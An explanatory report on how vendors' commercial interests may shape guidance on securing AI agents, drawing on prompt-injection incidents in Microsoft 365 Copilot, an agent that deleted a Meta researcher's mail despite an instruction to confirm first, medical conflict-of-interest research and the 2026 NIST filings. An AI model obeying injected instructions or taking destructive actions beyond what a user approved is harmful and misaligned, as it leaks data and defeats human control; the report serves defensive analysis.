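# How Vendor Incentives Shape Published Guidance on Securing AI Agents

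## What AI agents need protecting from, and who writes the advice

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out on someone's behalf through tools, services or a computer. Because an agent can edit code, book flights or send emails, a mistake or an attack can lead to an unwanted action, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Organisations trying to prevent this can draw on a growing body of guidance, which here means any published document on how to secure AI agents, from a product manual to a government advisory. Companies that sell agents, host them or sell products to guard them write much of this guidance. People who have to follow it or turn it into rules need to know whether it favours what those companies sell and, if so, whether that makes it worse.

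The field has no settled definition of an agent, but the working definitions are similar. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a list of questions the US standards agency put to the public in January, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools and lets it act at its own discretion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its reply (2026) that agents decide what actions to take and then take them, using outside tools and services to reach a user's goals.

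Suppose an AI office assistant can read an employee's email, search the company's files and send messages. The employee asks it to check what a supplier wrote about a late delivery and to reply with the current schedule. The assistant's software passes the request to a language model, which responds with a call to the mail tool. The software runs the call and adds the supplier's email to the model's input. The model then calls the file search, receives the schedule in the same way, and calls the send function. By the end, the employee's request, the supplier's email and the company's file are all in one stretch of text, and the model has to determine which parts are instructions.

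### What can go wrong

Prompt injection exploits that weakness. An attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. An outsider could get the company's price list without a password by sending an email with a line telling the assistant to find the list and send it to an outside address. The employee may never see the line, and Anthropic concedes that the agent has "no reliable way" to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

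Researchers keep finding flaws of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes one that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes using crafted links. The security firm Varonis discovered it and Microsoft patched it. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to make Copilot leak data. The injected instructions arrived in emails, and the victim didn't have to click anything.

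How much an injected instruction can cost depends on what the agent is able to do. Excessive agency is harm made possible because an agent has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a ranked list of risks from a non-profit security community, illustrates it with a close relative of the office assistant. A developer wants an app that summarises incoming mail, but the plugin the developer picks can send mail as well. A malicious email then tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. There is a remedy for each kind of excess:

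- a plugin that can only read mail, against surplus functions;
- a login to the mail service that grants read-only access, against surplus permissions;
- a person who reviews each draft and presses "send", against surplus autonomy.

The office assistant is harder to restrict because sending messages is part of its job. Its owner could still limit who it can message, or let it search only the folders the employee needs for work.

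OWASP's definition applies whatever made the model go wrong, even if no attacker was involved. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to update a new supplier on a project. The assistant finds an internal memo on how much the company is willing to pay and puts the figure in the message. It had permission to open the memo and to send the message. Anthropic gives similar cases. One agent, told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, deletes both sets when the user meant only the overlap. Another has no access to the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it is allowed to read.

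This has happened to Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting mail from her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them. The database also records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses a long session so the model can continue.

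Software bugs can also do harm without an attacker. Doyle (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Exposed Confidential Emails* that a coding error early in the year let Copilot read and summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to prevent this.

Security frameworks have had trouble classifying cases in which nothing malfunctioned. The risks NIST asks about do include uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. But Anthropic argues that NIST's existing documents assume either an outside attacker or a person deliberately misusing the system, and that even confidentiality, integrity and availability are too narrow a set of concerns. The agent that inferred salaries, for example, did not technically breach confidentiality, because it had access to every document it read.

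### Where controls can sit

A control is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs harm. Anthropic sorts the places where one can sit into four layers:

- the model;
- the tools it can call;
- the harness, meaning the software that runs the loop, formats the tool calls and carries context from step to step;
- the execution environment, which fixes the files and networks that the whole thing can reach.

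NIST instead separates model-level, system-level and human-oversight controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, divides its advice into design, development, deployment and operation stages. The four layers are the most useful of these groupings for asking who profits, because businesses tend to sell products for particular layers.

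Anthropic's own view is that the harness and the environment determine what a failure costs. A model that falls for an injected email inside a tight sandbox does little damage, and the same model with broad file access and a store of passwords does a lot. It is a notable thing for a seller of models to write, since it plays down the robustness of the model as a selling point. It also puts much of the work on whoever deploys the agent. (Anthropic sells harnesses too, so the line between its own duties and its customers' depends on the product.)

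Six families of control come up again and again.

Guardrails are filters or classifiers placed around a model to block harmful inputs or outputs. For the office assistant, a guardrail might scan each incoming email for text that reads like an instruction. Anthropic, which uses such classifiers, warns that one tuned to a particular attack pattern will miss others.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and it is most effective when applied to the tools the agent can call. It protects against both prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes, because an agent can't misuse a function it doesn't have. But it can't remove access that the task requires, so an agent asked to clear out a mailbox must still be able to delete messages.

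Sandboxing restricts the agent's execution environment, so the boundary holds whatever the model does. Rules on outgoing network traffic matter most for preventing theft, because stolen data has to leave the sandbox somehow. The office assistant can send email, so data could still leave that way even if the sandbox blocks every other connection.

Agent identity covers the credentials and records that show which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permissions. It applies mainly to the connection between the agent and its tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and be listed in a trusted registry, with access denied to unlisted agents. If the office assistant uses the employee's login, the mail server cannot distinguish which of the two sent the price list. Identity measures don't help when an email tricks a properly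 identified agent.

Monitoring records and checks what the agent does. The harness is the natural place to do this because every tool call passes through it. The six agencies ask operators to log internal steps as well as inputs and outputs, and to keep agents from writing to the logs. OWASP says logging will not prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage.

Human approval requires a person to confirm an agent's action before it happens. The agencies want it for high-impact actions, with designers or operators, rather than the agent, deciding when it applies. Anthropic accepts approval as a backstop but warns that people who face hundreds of prompts start clicking through them. In its usage data, experienced users let the agent proceed without approval about twice as often as new users did, and also interrupted it more.

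The same control can be strong or weak depending on where it is enforced. Yue's instruction to get human approval was part of the text the model was working from, and by her account it was lost when the software condensed that text. OWASP suggests building the approval step into the tool or the system behind it. If a mail tool cannot delete anything until a person presses a button, the control still works when the model no longer has the instruction.

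### Who writes the advice

The table classifies the main kinds of author by their source of funding and their position in the market. The categories are approximate, and some organisations belong in several rows.

| Author | What it sells, or what its funding is for | Layer its business occupies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI labs, such as Anthropic | Access to models, and finished agents | Model; harness for their own agents |
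| Cloud platforms, such as Microsoft | Computing, data storage, office software, services for building agents | Execution environment; often tools and harness |
| Identity firms | Logins, credentials, permission management | The junction between agent and tools |
| Security-product firms, such as Varonis | Filters, monitoring, data protection, attack testing | Around the model, the harness and the network |
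| Consultancies | Assessments, audits, implementation work | None of their own; they sell labour at every layer |
| Consortia, such as OWASP | Shared lists and standards, with sponsors' money and volunteers' time | None, though sponsors and contributors may occupy any |
| Standards bodies, such as NIST | Measurement, guidelines and, in NIST's case, the promotion of secure adoption | None |
| Government agencies, such as the Australian Signals Directorate | Defence of public bodies and critical infrastructure | None |
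| Academics | Research, on public or company grants | None; they often test models and harnesses |
| Independent researchers | Reputation, bug bounties, talks, consulting | None; they go wherever the flaw is |

These boundaries are rough. Google, for example, trains models, runs a cloud and owns Android, and Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells app makers how to limit what a model inside an app can do. A consortium's list can also have many contributors. OWASP (2026) announced four new corporate sponsors along with its latest list, which moves excessive agency up to third place.

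Authors with nothing to sell still have institutional aims. NIST says in its request that it is asking partly because insecurity could hold back adoption and so American competitiveness. The six agencies, whose job is defence, tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agency is probably more likely to be blamed for a break-in than for work that nobody automated.

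Interested guidance is guidance whose author gains commercially or institutionally if readers follow it. Such advice may still be correct. A product match is narrower and easier to check. It occurs when guidance recommends a control from a category of product or service that its author sells. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), an article on the website of the security and cloud company Akamai, is a clear example. It calls early detection of attackers' probing critical to stopping multistage attacks, and its next point introduces Akamai's Firewall for AI.

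Checking only whether advice favors the author's products will miss some interests, because an author can also gain from advice against something. Anthropic asks NIST for identity standards that do not turn intermediaries into gatekeepers that can block agents or charge them for access by default. Anthropic has no identity product at stake, but it has an interest because it sells web-browsing agents that such gatekeepers could block or charge.

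### Three questions to keep apart

Does the author have an interest? A price list, a sponsor page or an agency's mandate will usually settle that.

It is hard to show that a vendor's interest shapes its advice, and a match between the advice and the vendor's product does not prove it. A firm may recommend monitoring because it sells monitoring. But its founders may also have chosen that business because they already thought agents lacked monitoring, or its staff may write about monitoring because that is what they know. Reading one document alone cannot separate these explanations. It can help to compare the document with others, for example with advice from authors who face the same risks but sell something else, or with the same author's advice on a subject where it has nothing to gain.

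The answers to the other two questions don't settle whether the advice is sound. Varonis sells data security, so a report that an office assistant leaks data is good for its business, but Microsoft still had a real flaw to patch. The flaw confirms the finding, but a recommendation to buy a Varonis product would need its own test. Advice from authors with no product needs testing too. The six agencies gain no sales by telling organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work, but that advice could still be too cautious for an office assistant whose owner has removed almost all of its tools.

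## Why a seller's advice might be biased, and what other fields found when they measured it

A company can slant its security advice without any of its employees lying. It may recommend what it knows how to build, omit risks its own product creates, leave the reader to pay for security controls, or recommend measures that nobody can prove unnecessary. Researchers had described most of these biases years before companies began selling AI agents.

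### How selling could bend advice

Suppose a firm that sells guardrails writes a guide to protecting the office assistant from malicious email. Its engineers have spent years looking at injected text, so they write at length about scanning incoming mail, and much of what they write is good. They write less about narrowing the assistant's access to the mail server, because that has never been their job. Even if every sentence in the guide were true, a reader who took length as a sign of importance would conclude that filters matter most.

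The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), explained why a software company might neglect risks it creates. A platform such as Windows becomes more valuable as more people write programs for it, so its maker has to attract developers early, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but they often had no effect because most applications ran with administrator rights or the equivalent. Anderson thought it was rational in such a market to ship early and fix security later. Agent platforms plausibly face the same pressure. They attract customers by connecting to mailboxes, calendars and file stores, and each connection increases the harm an injected instruction could do. A platform's maker could write a careful guide to configuring these connections without considering whether they should be on by default.

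Who pays for a failure also matters. Anderson's best-known example is cash machine fraud. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks surely differed in other ways, but it is plausible, as Anderson concluded, that problems are likely where the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails.

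Advice can shift burdens much as a liability rule can. If a vendor's manual tells customers to review every action an agent takes, those who comply spend time doing so, and the vendor can point to the manual when the others come to harm. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ordinary users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. The effort it demands far outweighs the direct costs of the attacks it protects them from, which are generally small, and its benefit is often speculative.

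In a 2016 talk, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley put a number on two standard pieces of password advice: make every password random and strong, and never use one twice. For N accounts, each with a password of log₂S random bits, a person has to remember

N × log₂S + log₂(N!) bits.

With 100 accounts and 40 bits per password, a user must memorise 4,000 bits for the passwords themselves and 524 bits for which password belongs to which account. The total of 4,524 bits is equivalent to memorising pi to 1,361 places. Nobody can do this without writing the passwords down or using software to store them, even though each piece of advice sounds reasonable alone.

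A similar calculation applies to human approval of an agent's actions. An employee who approves 200 actions a day at fifteen seconds each spends 50 minutes on it, while the person who wrote the recommendation spends none. Herley's conclusion only partly applies here, because he was writing about individuals with little to lose. A company whose agent can leak its customer records may well decide that the approvals are worth 50 minutes a day.

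Experience often can't weed out security advice that is too burdensome. Suppose a vendor claims that no agent is secure without a runtime monitor. To refute this, a sceptic would have to show that some agent without a monitor is secure, but an agent that nobody has broken may simply be one that nobody has attacked properly. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues more generally that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. One successful attack can therefore disprove a claim that a control is sufficient, but no evidence can disprove a claim that a control is necessary. As a result, news of an attack can add a control to the list of required ones, and nothing comparable removes it.

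Even small questions can stay unsettled for this reason. Herley's talk mentions the dispute over whether login pages should hide passwords as people type them. Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on security, took a side in June 2009 and a week later conceded that he had probably been wrong.

The asymmetry benefits anyone who sells controls, but it equally protects everyone else who recommends them from refutation, including a government agency whose checklist is too long. It applies only to absolute claims. An outsider can check a vendor's claim that its monitor stops 300 out of 500 listed attacks and interrupts one legitimate task in 50.

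### Promotion and selection

A white paper may emphasize identity because the marketing department wants to promote a product, but the same emphasis could also come from selection. Founders who already believed that identity was the central problem hire people who agree and meet customers whose identity systems have failed. When they write a guide, they put identity first, and they would have done so even with nothing to sell.

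Medicine has struggled with this distinction too. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) begins with EXCEL, a trial in which cardiologists and surgeons compared stents with bypass surgery. After five years, the treatments did not differ on the trial's main measure, which combined death, stroke and heart attack. However, deaths from any cause were higher with stents, and the trial manuscript played this down. The chair of the surgical committee resigned during the manuscript's submission, and the European surgeons' association later withdrew from a joint guideline with the cardiologists.

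Cardiologists insert stents, and they may sincerely think that stents are better. But Abbott Vascular, which made the stents, had sponsored the trial, and the authors included its employees and academics with financial ties to it. Readers could not tell from the manuscript whether money or conviction had shaped it.

The distinction makes little difference to a practitioner deciding whether to rely on the identity company's white paper, because the paper has the same gaps either way. It matters more when choosing a remedy, since readers can identify a paid promoter from a list of payments, but not a sincere believer. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues cite a study of 200 clinical trials in which 57% disclosed financial interests and only 4% disclosed any other kind. Sincere belief is also some evidence, since a founder who committed a career to identity presumably had reasons.

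Security companies form only around controls that someone can earn a living from. Deleting the "send" function from a mail plugin and deciding not to use an agent for payroll are both free, so founders have no product to raise money for. Because of this selection, a reader could survey every security company in the market, find them all honest, and still hear too little about the cheapest controls.

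### Reasons to expect less bias

Sellers also have reasons to give good advice, such as protecting their reputations. A vendor that tells customers its filter is enough will look foolish when a researcher publishes a way around it, so concern for reputation probably restrains such claims. It does less to prevent unnecessary advice, because no incident will ever show that a control was unnecessary, which is the asymmetry Herley described. Omissions are also hard to punish, because when an agent leaks a file, people ask who built the agent and who configured it, but seldom whose white paper left out a warning.

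Customers who insist on security should also restrain vendors. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, writes that many companies and government agencies are delaying adoption of agents because autonomy and tool use make agents hard to control. If so, platform makers are losing sales because their agents are insecure, and they have a strong motive to make them more secure.

Buyers cannot easily judge the quality of security products. Anderson explained the consequences using the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. In a market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which is which, buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, customers who want security may end up rewarding whatever looks secure.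 Anderson added that managers often buy products they know to be mediocre from big-name suppliers, since this lowers their chance of being fired when something goes wrong.

Outside evaluation is the usual answer, but its value depends on who hires the evaluator. Under the American government's Orange Book scheme, the government itself tested the products it was going to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory to do the testing, and so has a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and thought the scheme had worked in none of them, though disputes are not a fair sample of evaluations. Customer demand does push sellers towards good security, but only as far as customers can tell it from bad.

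The most direct argument against worrying comes from the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington research group. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) review the comments that companies and others sent to NIST in March and judge that regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, isn't currently a major issue. Model makers, identity vendors, cloud platforms, monitoring companies and sandbox builders all sent comments, and no layer is concentrated enough for a single firm's preferences to define the framework.

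Rivalry between vendors probably makes it harder for a single firm to write the rules in its own favor. If an identity company wanted NIST to treat identity as the whole of agent security, companies that build sandboxes would oppose it. But vendors that work on different layers of security can avoid conflict by each adding a control, which produces a longer list that includes everyone's product. Rivalry also doesn't correct for interests the vendors share, such as wanting customers to deploy agents in the first place. And it doesn't help a practitioner who reads only one vendor's guide.

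Wallsten and Oh Lam caution that NIST's choice of a standard for agent identity will give the winning company a lasting advantage. Several companies want NIST to build on their particular approach, and every other firm will have to build against whichever design it chooses. A market that is fragmented while companies compete to write the standard can therefore become much less fragmented afterwards. Making the standard voluntary wouldn't change this much, they argue, because courts would probably treat it as the benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers would copy it into their requirements.

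### What medicine measured

These arguments don't show how large the bias is. Medicine has the best measurements, because many researchers with different funders have studied the same drugs.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, is the source of the most cited figures. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies more often found that the sponsor's product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored ones would. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and if it includes 1, there may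 be no difference. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34, with an interval from 1.19 to 1.51. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. On harms, they had only four papers, and the interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

Two of their smaller findings bear on written advice. Conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others (0.83, from 0.70 to 0.98), so part of the slant entered when researchers interpreted their data. Sponsored studies were also no worse on the standard checks of method, and they more often kept patients or researchers from knowing who had received which treatment (blinding), so a reader who looked only for sloppy methods would have missed the problem.

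Guidance on agents resembles a clinical guideline more than a trial, and the evidence on conflicts of interest is more limited for guidelines. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020), a BMJ review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, compared how often documents recommended a drug or device when their authors had financial conflicts of interest and when they had none.

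| Type of document | Number compared | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but each one's interval includes 1. Only the interval for the combined estimate excludes 1, and Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to combine the types after the fact. Of the 21 underlying studies, 15 also had a problem with confounding because they compared documents that could differ in other ways, such as covering different drugs for different patients. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023) concludes that nobody knows how much conflicts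 influence guidelines.

The closest thing to a measurement of selection by profession in the same BMJ review is a study of whether guidelines recommended routine breast cancer screening, which radiologists carry out. Guidelines with radiologists among the authors recommended it about twice as often (a ratio of 2.10), but there were only 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77. Six years later, Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues still described the evidence on professional and intellectual interests as limited.

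Outside medicine, some of the reported effects are much bigger. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. These numbers are small, and the four-to-eight figure is an odds ratio, which makes the gap look wider than a risk ratio would when favourable findings are common.

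### Newer work, and why the raw gap can mislead

Comparisons like these can mislead because a drug company may sponsor trials of the drugs it has good reason to think will work, and those trials ought to come out better. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by looking at antidepressants and antipsychotics, where different funders have often tested the same pair of drugs against each other. For example, Wyeth's Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded and in one of the other three.

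Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same competitor without the maker. (The gap was 0.17 standard deviations, and the average advantage of a drug over its comparator was 0.35.) Oostrom also confirmed an innocent explanation for part of the raw gap, which is that companies funded trials of more effective drugs. Less innocently, they also chose weaker competitors.

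Her most useful finding for other fields is that most of the difference in results between sponsored and unsponsored trials came from publication. Trials in which the maker's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the difference shrank when she added unpublished trials. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in length, dosage and patients. The difference was also smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other changes in those years may explain part of the drop. The result rests mainly on antidepressants and was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone.

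Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), some of whom also worked on the Cochrane and BMJ reviews, found less bias. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* drew on 2,725 trials and measured the size of the reported benefit instead of counting favourable verdicts. A value below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit. The overall value was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), so they could not rule out that funding made no difference. They then split the studies by what each had measured. The value was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) for commercial funding as such, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%, where there was a high risk that the funder had influenced the trial. They had planned this split beforehand but still called for others to confirm the result.

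A larger project to pool such data is under way. Its preliminary figure is 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the trials and reported in an abstract for the Peer Review Congress.

The 2017 Cochrane review remains the standard reference, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, still cites its figure for favourable conclusions. Hilda Bastian, a member of two Australian committees that advise on conflicts of interest, complains in PLOS Blogs' *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* that the review never defined sponsorship precisely. The review doesn't separate a company that runs a trial from one that only supplies the pills, and the 2023 result suggests that this is the distinction that matters.

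*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with favourable results probably attract more citations, which would help explain why both percentages are so high.

### How far this carries over to AI agents

Research in medicine gives good reason to expect some bias in vendors' security guidance, but it can't be used to estimate how much. The two fields are most alike in the reader's position. A hospital doctor cannot rerun a trial, and most companies cannot test a guardrail against a skilled attacker, so both depend on people who know more and may have something to sell.

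In some respects, agent security looks worse than medicine. The person with a conflict of interest on a clinical guideline is often a doctor who receives a consulting fee and sits on a panel with colleagues who may not. A vendor writes its own guide and chooses the topic, the evidence and the wording. If influence over the work matters more than money, as Nejstgaard and colleagues found in 2023, vendor guidance is the case where that influence is greatest. Nothing like trial registration requires a security company to announce its tests in advance, so it can run ten and publish only the three that went well.

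Other differences from medicine make bias in security guidance less worrying. A vendor's name is on the cover of its guide, so readers can discount what it says, whereas a doctor's consulting fee may be disclosed only in a footnote or not at all. Attackers also test security advice in public, without waiting for anyone to fund a trial. And while a patient usually takes one drug instead of another, a company can use a sandbox and a filter together, so a biased author has little need to recommend the wrong control. Bias is more likely to affect how much space the author gives each control and what the author leaves out.

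The size of the medical effect is also a reason not to dismiss advice from interested parties. Even if conflicts of interest caused the whole difference behind the combined estimate of 1.26, authors without conflicts would still have made 100 of every 126 favourable recommendations that conflicted authors made, or about four in five.

### Signs to look for

If commercial interest shapes guidance on agents, readers should be able to find signs of it by comparing documents. For each sign below, finding the opposite would count against the idea.

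| What to compare | If interest shapes the advice | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis | Authors give the controls they sell more space and a higher rank than other authors do | Authors with different products rank controls in roughly the same order |
| Omission | Authors pass over the risks of their own products, and controls that nobody can sell | Authors describe their own products' flaws and recommend removing tools or doing without an agent |
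| Burden | Authors give readers work that the authors could do more cheaply, such as fixing unsafe defaults | Authors change the defaults, or say what the work will cost the reader |
| Timing | Authors begin to stress a control around the time they begin to sell it | Authors stressed the control well before they sold it |
| Quality of evidence | Authors call their own controls essential on the strength of private tests, or none | Authors publish outside tests of their own controls, including the failures |

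Emphasis is the easiest of these to count, but it cannot separate promotion from selection, since a sincere identity company and a cynical one will both write mostly about identity. Timing helps more, because founders who always believed identity was important will have said so in talks and papers before they had a product. A company that first stresses identity in the month it buys an identity firm looks more like a promoter. A new kind of attack may still have prompted both the purchase and the advice, but in that case authors with nothing to sell should have changed their advice at about the same time.

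A statement against interest, meaning advice or an admission that goes against its author's interests, is harder to dismiss as biased. Anthropic's view that limiting damage depends more on a model's surroundings than on the model is only a partial example, because the company also sells some of those surroundings. Omissions take more work to find, because a reader can't tell what a document leaves out without a list of risks from another source, such as a record of past incidents.

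## The same question put to everyone: the 2026 filings to the US standards agency

In most published guidance the author picks the topic, length and date, so two documents can differ for many reasons besides what their authors sell. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation removed several of those reasons in January 2026 by publishing 24 questions for anyone to answer by 9 March. The questions covered threats to AI agents, defences, ways to assess security, ways to restrict where agents act, and what government should do. NIST promised to post all relevant comments without redaction, so anyone can compare an identity company's answers with a bank's more directly than in any other body of writing on agent security.

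The respondents also knew that NIST might use their answers to write guidelines, so these filings are lobbying as well as advice. If commercial interest shapes guidance, it should show in them, perhaps more strongly than in a product manual.

The filings are harder to compare than the shared list of questions suggests. NIST let respondents skip questions and asked those short of time to concentrate on nine of them. Intel answered only the last group, on research and policy, while Twilio and Autodesk worked through all five groups. Respondents could also use a question to discuss something else. Question 4(e) is about whether agents are widely deployed on the open internet and how to track the volume of their traffic, but Anthropic spends most of its answer on who should be allowed to block agents or charge them.

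Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported more than 930 comments from organisations and individuals in the docket (the public file of comments). Wallsten and Oh Lam counted over 80 substantive filings in their June review for the Technology Policy Institute, which sorts the filings by position. They don't say how they decided which filings were substantive, and they present the review as a roundup of filings that people who follow technology policy might find interesting. Their count therefore partly reflects which filings they chose to include, and it probably favours organisations with policy staff.

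In NIST's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents present new threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters also wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help people share information and promote standards. Nearly every filer could endorse these points without hurting its own interests. A security firm benefits if customers believe the threats are new, and an agent maker benefits if the government helps remove a barrier to adoption. The differences appear only when the filings are sorted by what each filer sells.

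### Six companies and what they asked for

The table lists six companies' leading recommendations alongside their businesses. The entries for Okta, GoDaddy, Elastic and Nielsen are based on Wallsten and Oh Lam's review. Persona's entry comes from *Our comments to NIST*, a summary by Persona's director of government affairs (Wilkinson, 2026). Cognition's comes from the review and the company's own description of its product.

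| Filer | What it sells | Leading recommendation to NIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Identity verification | A verified person or organisation behind every agent |
| Okta | Logins and access management | Treating agents as "first-class digital identities" |
| GoDaddy | Domain names and web hosting | An Agent Name Service that ties each agent to a domain name |
| Elastic | Software for searching and monitoring logs | An "Agentic SOC", or security operations centre, that learns how agents normally behave, isolates suspicious ones and reverses what they did |
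| Nielsen | Audience data | Labels and metadata that record where data came from |
| Cognition | Devin, a coding agent that runs in virtual machines | Virtual machines rather than containers |

All six match what the company sells, though Nielsen's match is loose. Nielsen sells data rather than security, and a labelling scheme would help any company whose data is well documented. Its concern about poisoned data is also real, since NIST had listed this among the risks it was asking about.

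Wilkinson discloses that Persona has "a direct interest" in how agents will be identified. He notes that companies check who is using their systems by asking for something the user knows, something the user has and something the user is, each of which points to a particular person at a particular moment. An agent can satisfy all three because a person has legitimately handed over access, and it can then do things that person never sees. Wilkinson concludes that the chain of actions must start with a verified human or organisation, and that every later action must be traceable to them.

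Much of this holds up whether or not anyone buys from Persona. Persona's product comes in at the next step, where Wilkinson asks for high-assurance checks that can withstand deepfakes at the moment of delegation. An employee who starts the office assistant has already logged in to her work account. A further check of her face or passport would mainly help if an intruder had taken over the account. Its value therefore depends on how often intruders launch agents from stolen accounts, and Wilkinson gives no figure for that. (He does concede that verified identity won't close all the gaps.)

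GoDaddy's proposal also contains a useful idea, because people who receive a message from an unfamiliar agent want to know who runs it, and the internet already has a system for proving control of a name. GoDaddy runs a registry that checks an agent's domain and records the result in a log that is hard to alter. The scheme would make owning a domain a condition of being trusted, which would help a company that sells domains. GoDaddy would not sell a new domain for every agent, since a company can create any number of names under a domain it already owns. GoDaddy has pledged to hand the service to the Linux Foundation, which would reduce its control of the registry but not the demand for domains.

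A draft specification for the service describes NIST's request less accurately. The IETF's *ANS v2* (2026), which has a GoDaddy author, is an internet draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that sets the internet's technical standards. It cites NIST's request and the EU's AI Act as signs that regulators are moving toward "mandatory verifiable agent identity". NIST is not a regulator, and it did not propose such a requirement in any of its 24 questions. The request invited opinions from GoDaddy and others, and by April the draft was using it as evidence that GoDaddy's position would become law.

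On 16 March, a week after the deadline, SiliconANGLE (2026) covered a launch that let Okta's customers register agents as governed identities and assign each a human owner. Okta supported the launch with the argument it had made to NIST, that agents should be first-class identities. Its founders' convictions could explain both the product and the filing, despite timing that looks suspicious, because Okta was selling identity management long before there were agents to manage. NIST's own interest in identity may also be part of the explanation. In February its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about agent identity, so anyone following the agency knew it wanted to hear about the subject.

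Cognition published its argument twice, which makes it unusually easy to separate its security advice from its sales advice. Containers are a lightweight way to keep programs apart, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026), dated 20 April, explains that this is dangerous because agents write their own code and run arbitrary commands. An agent that breaks out through the kernel can reach the files, credentials and network connections of every other container. A virtual machine gives each session its own kernel. The company then describes how much work it took to build this for Devin and tells readers that building in-house is "the wrong call" for most enterprises.

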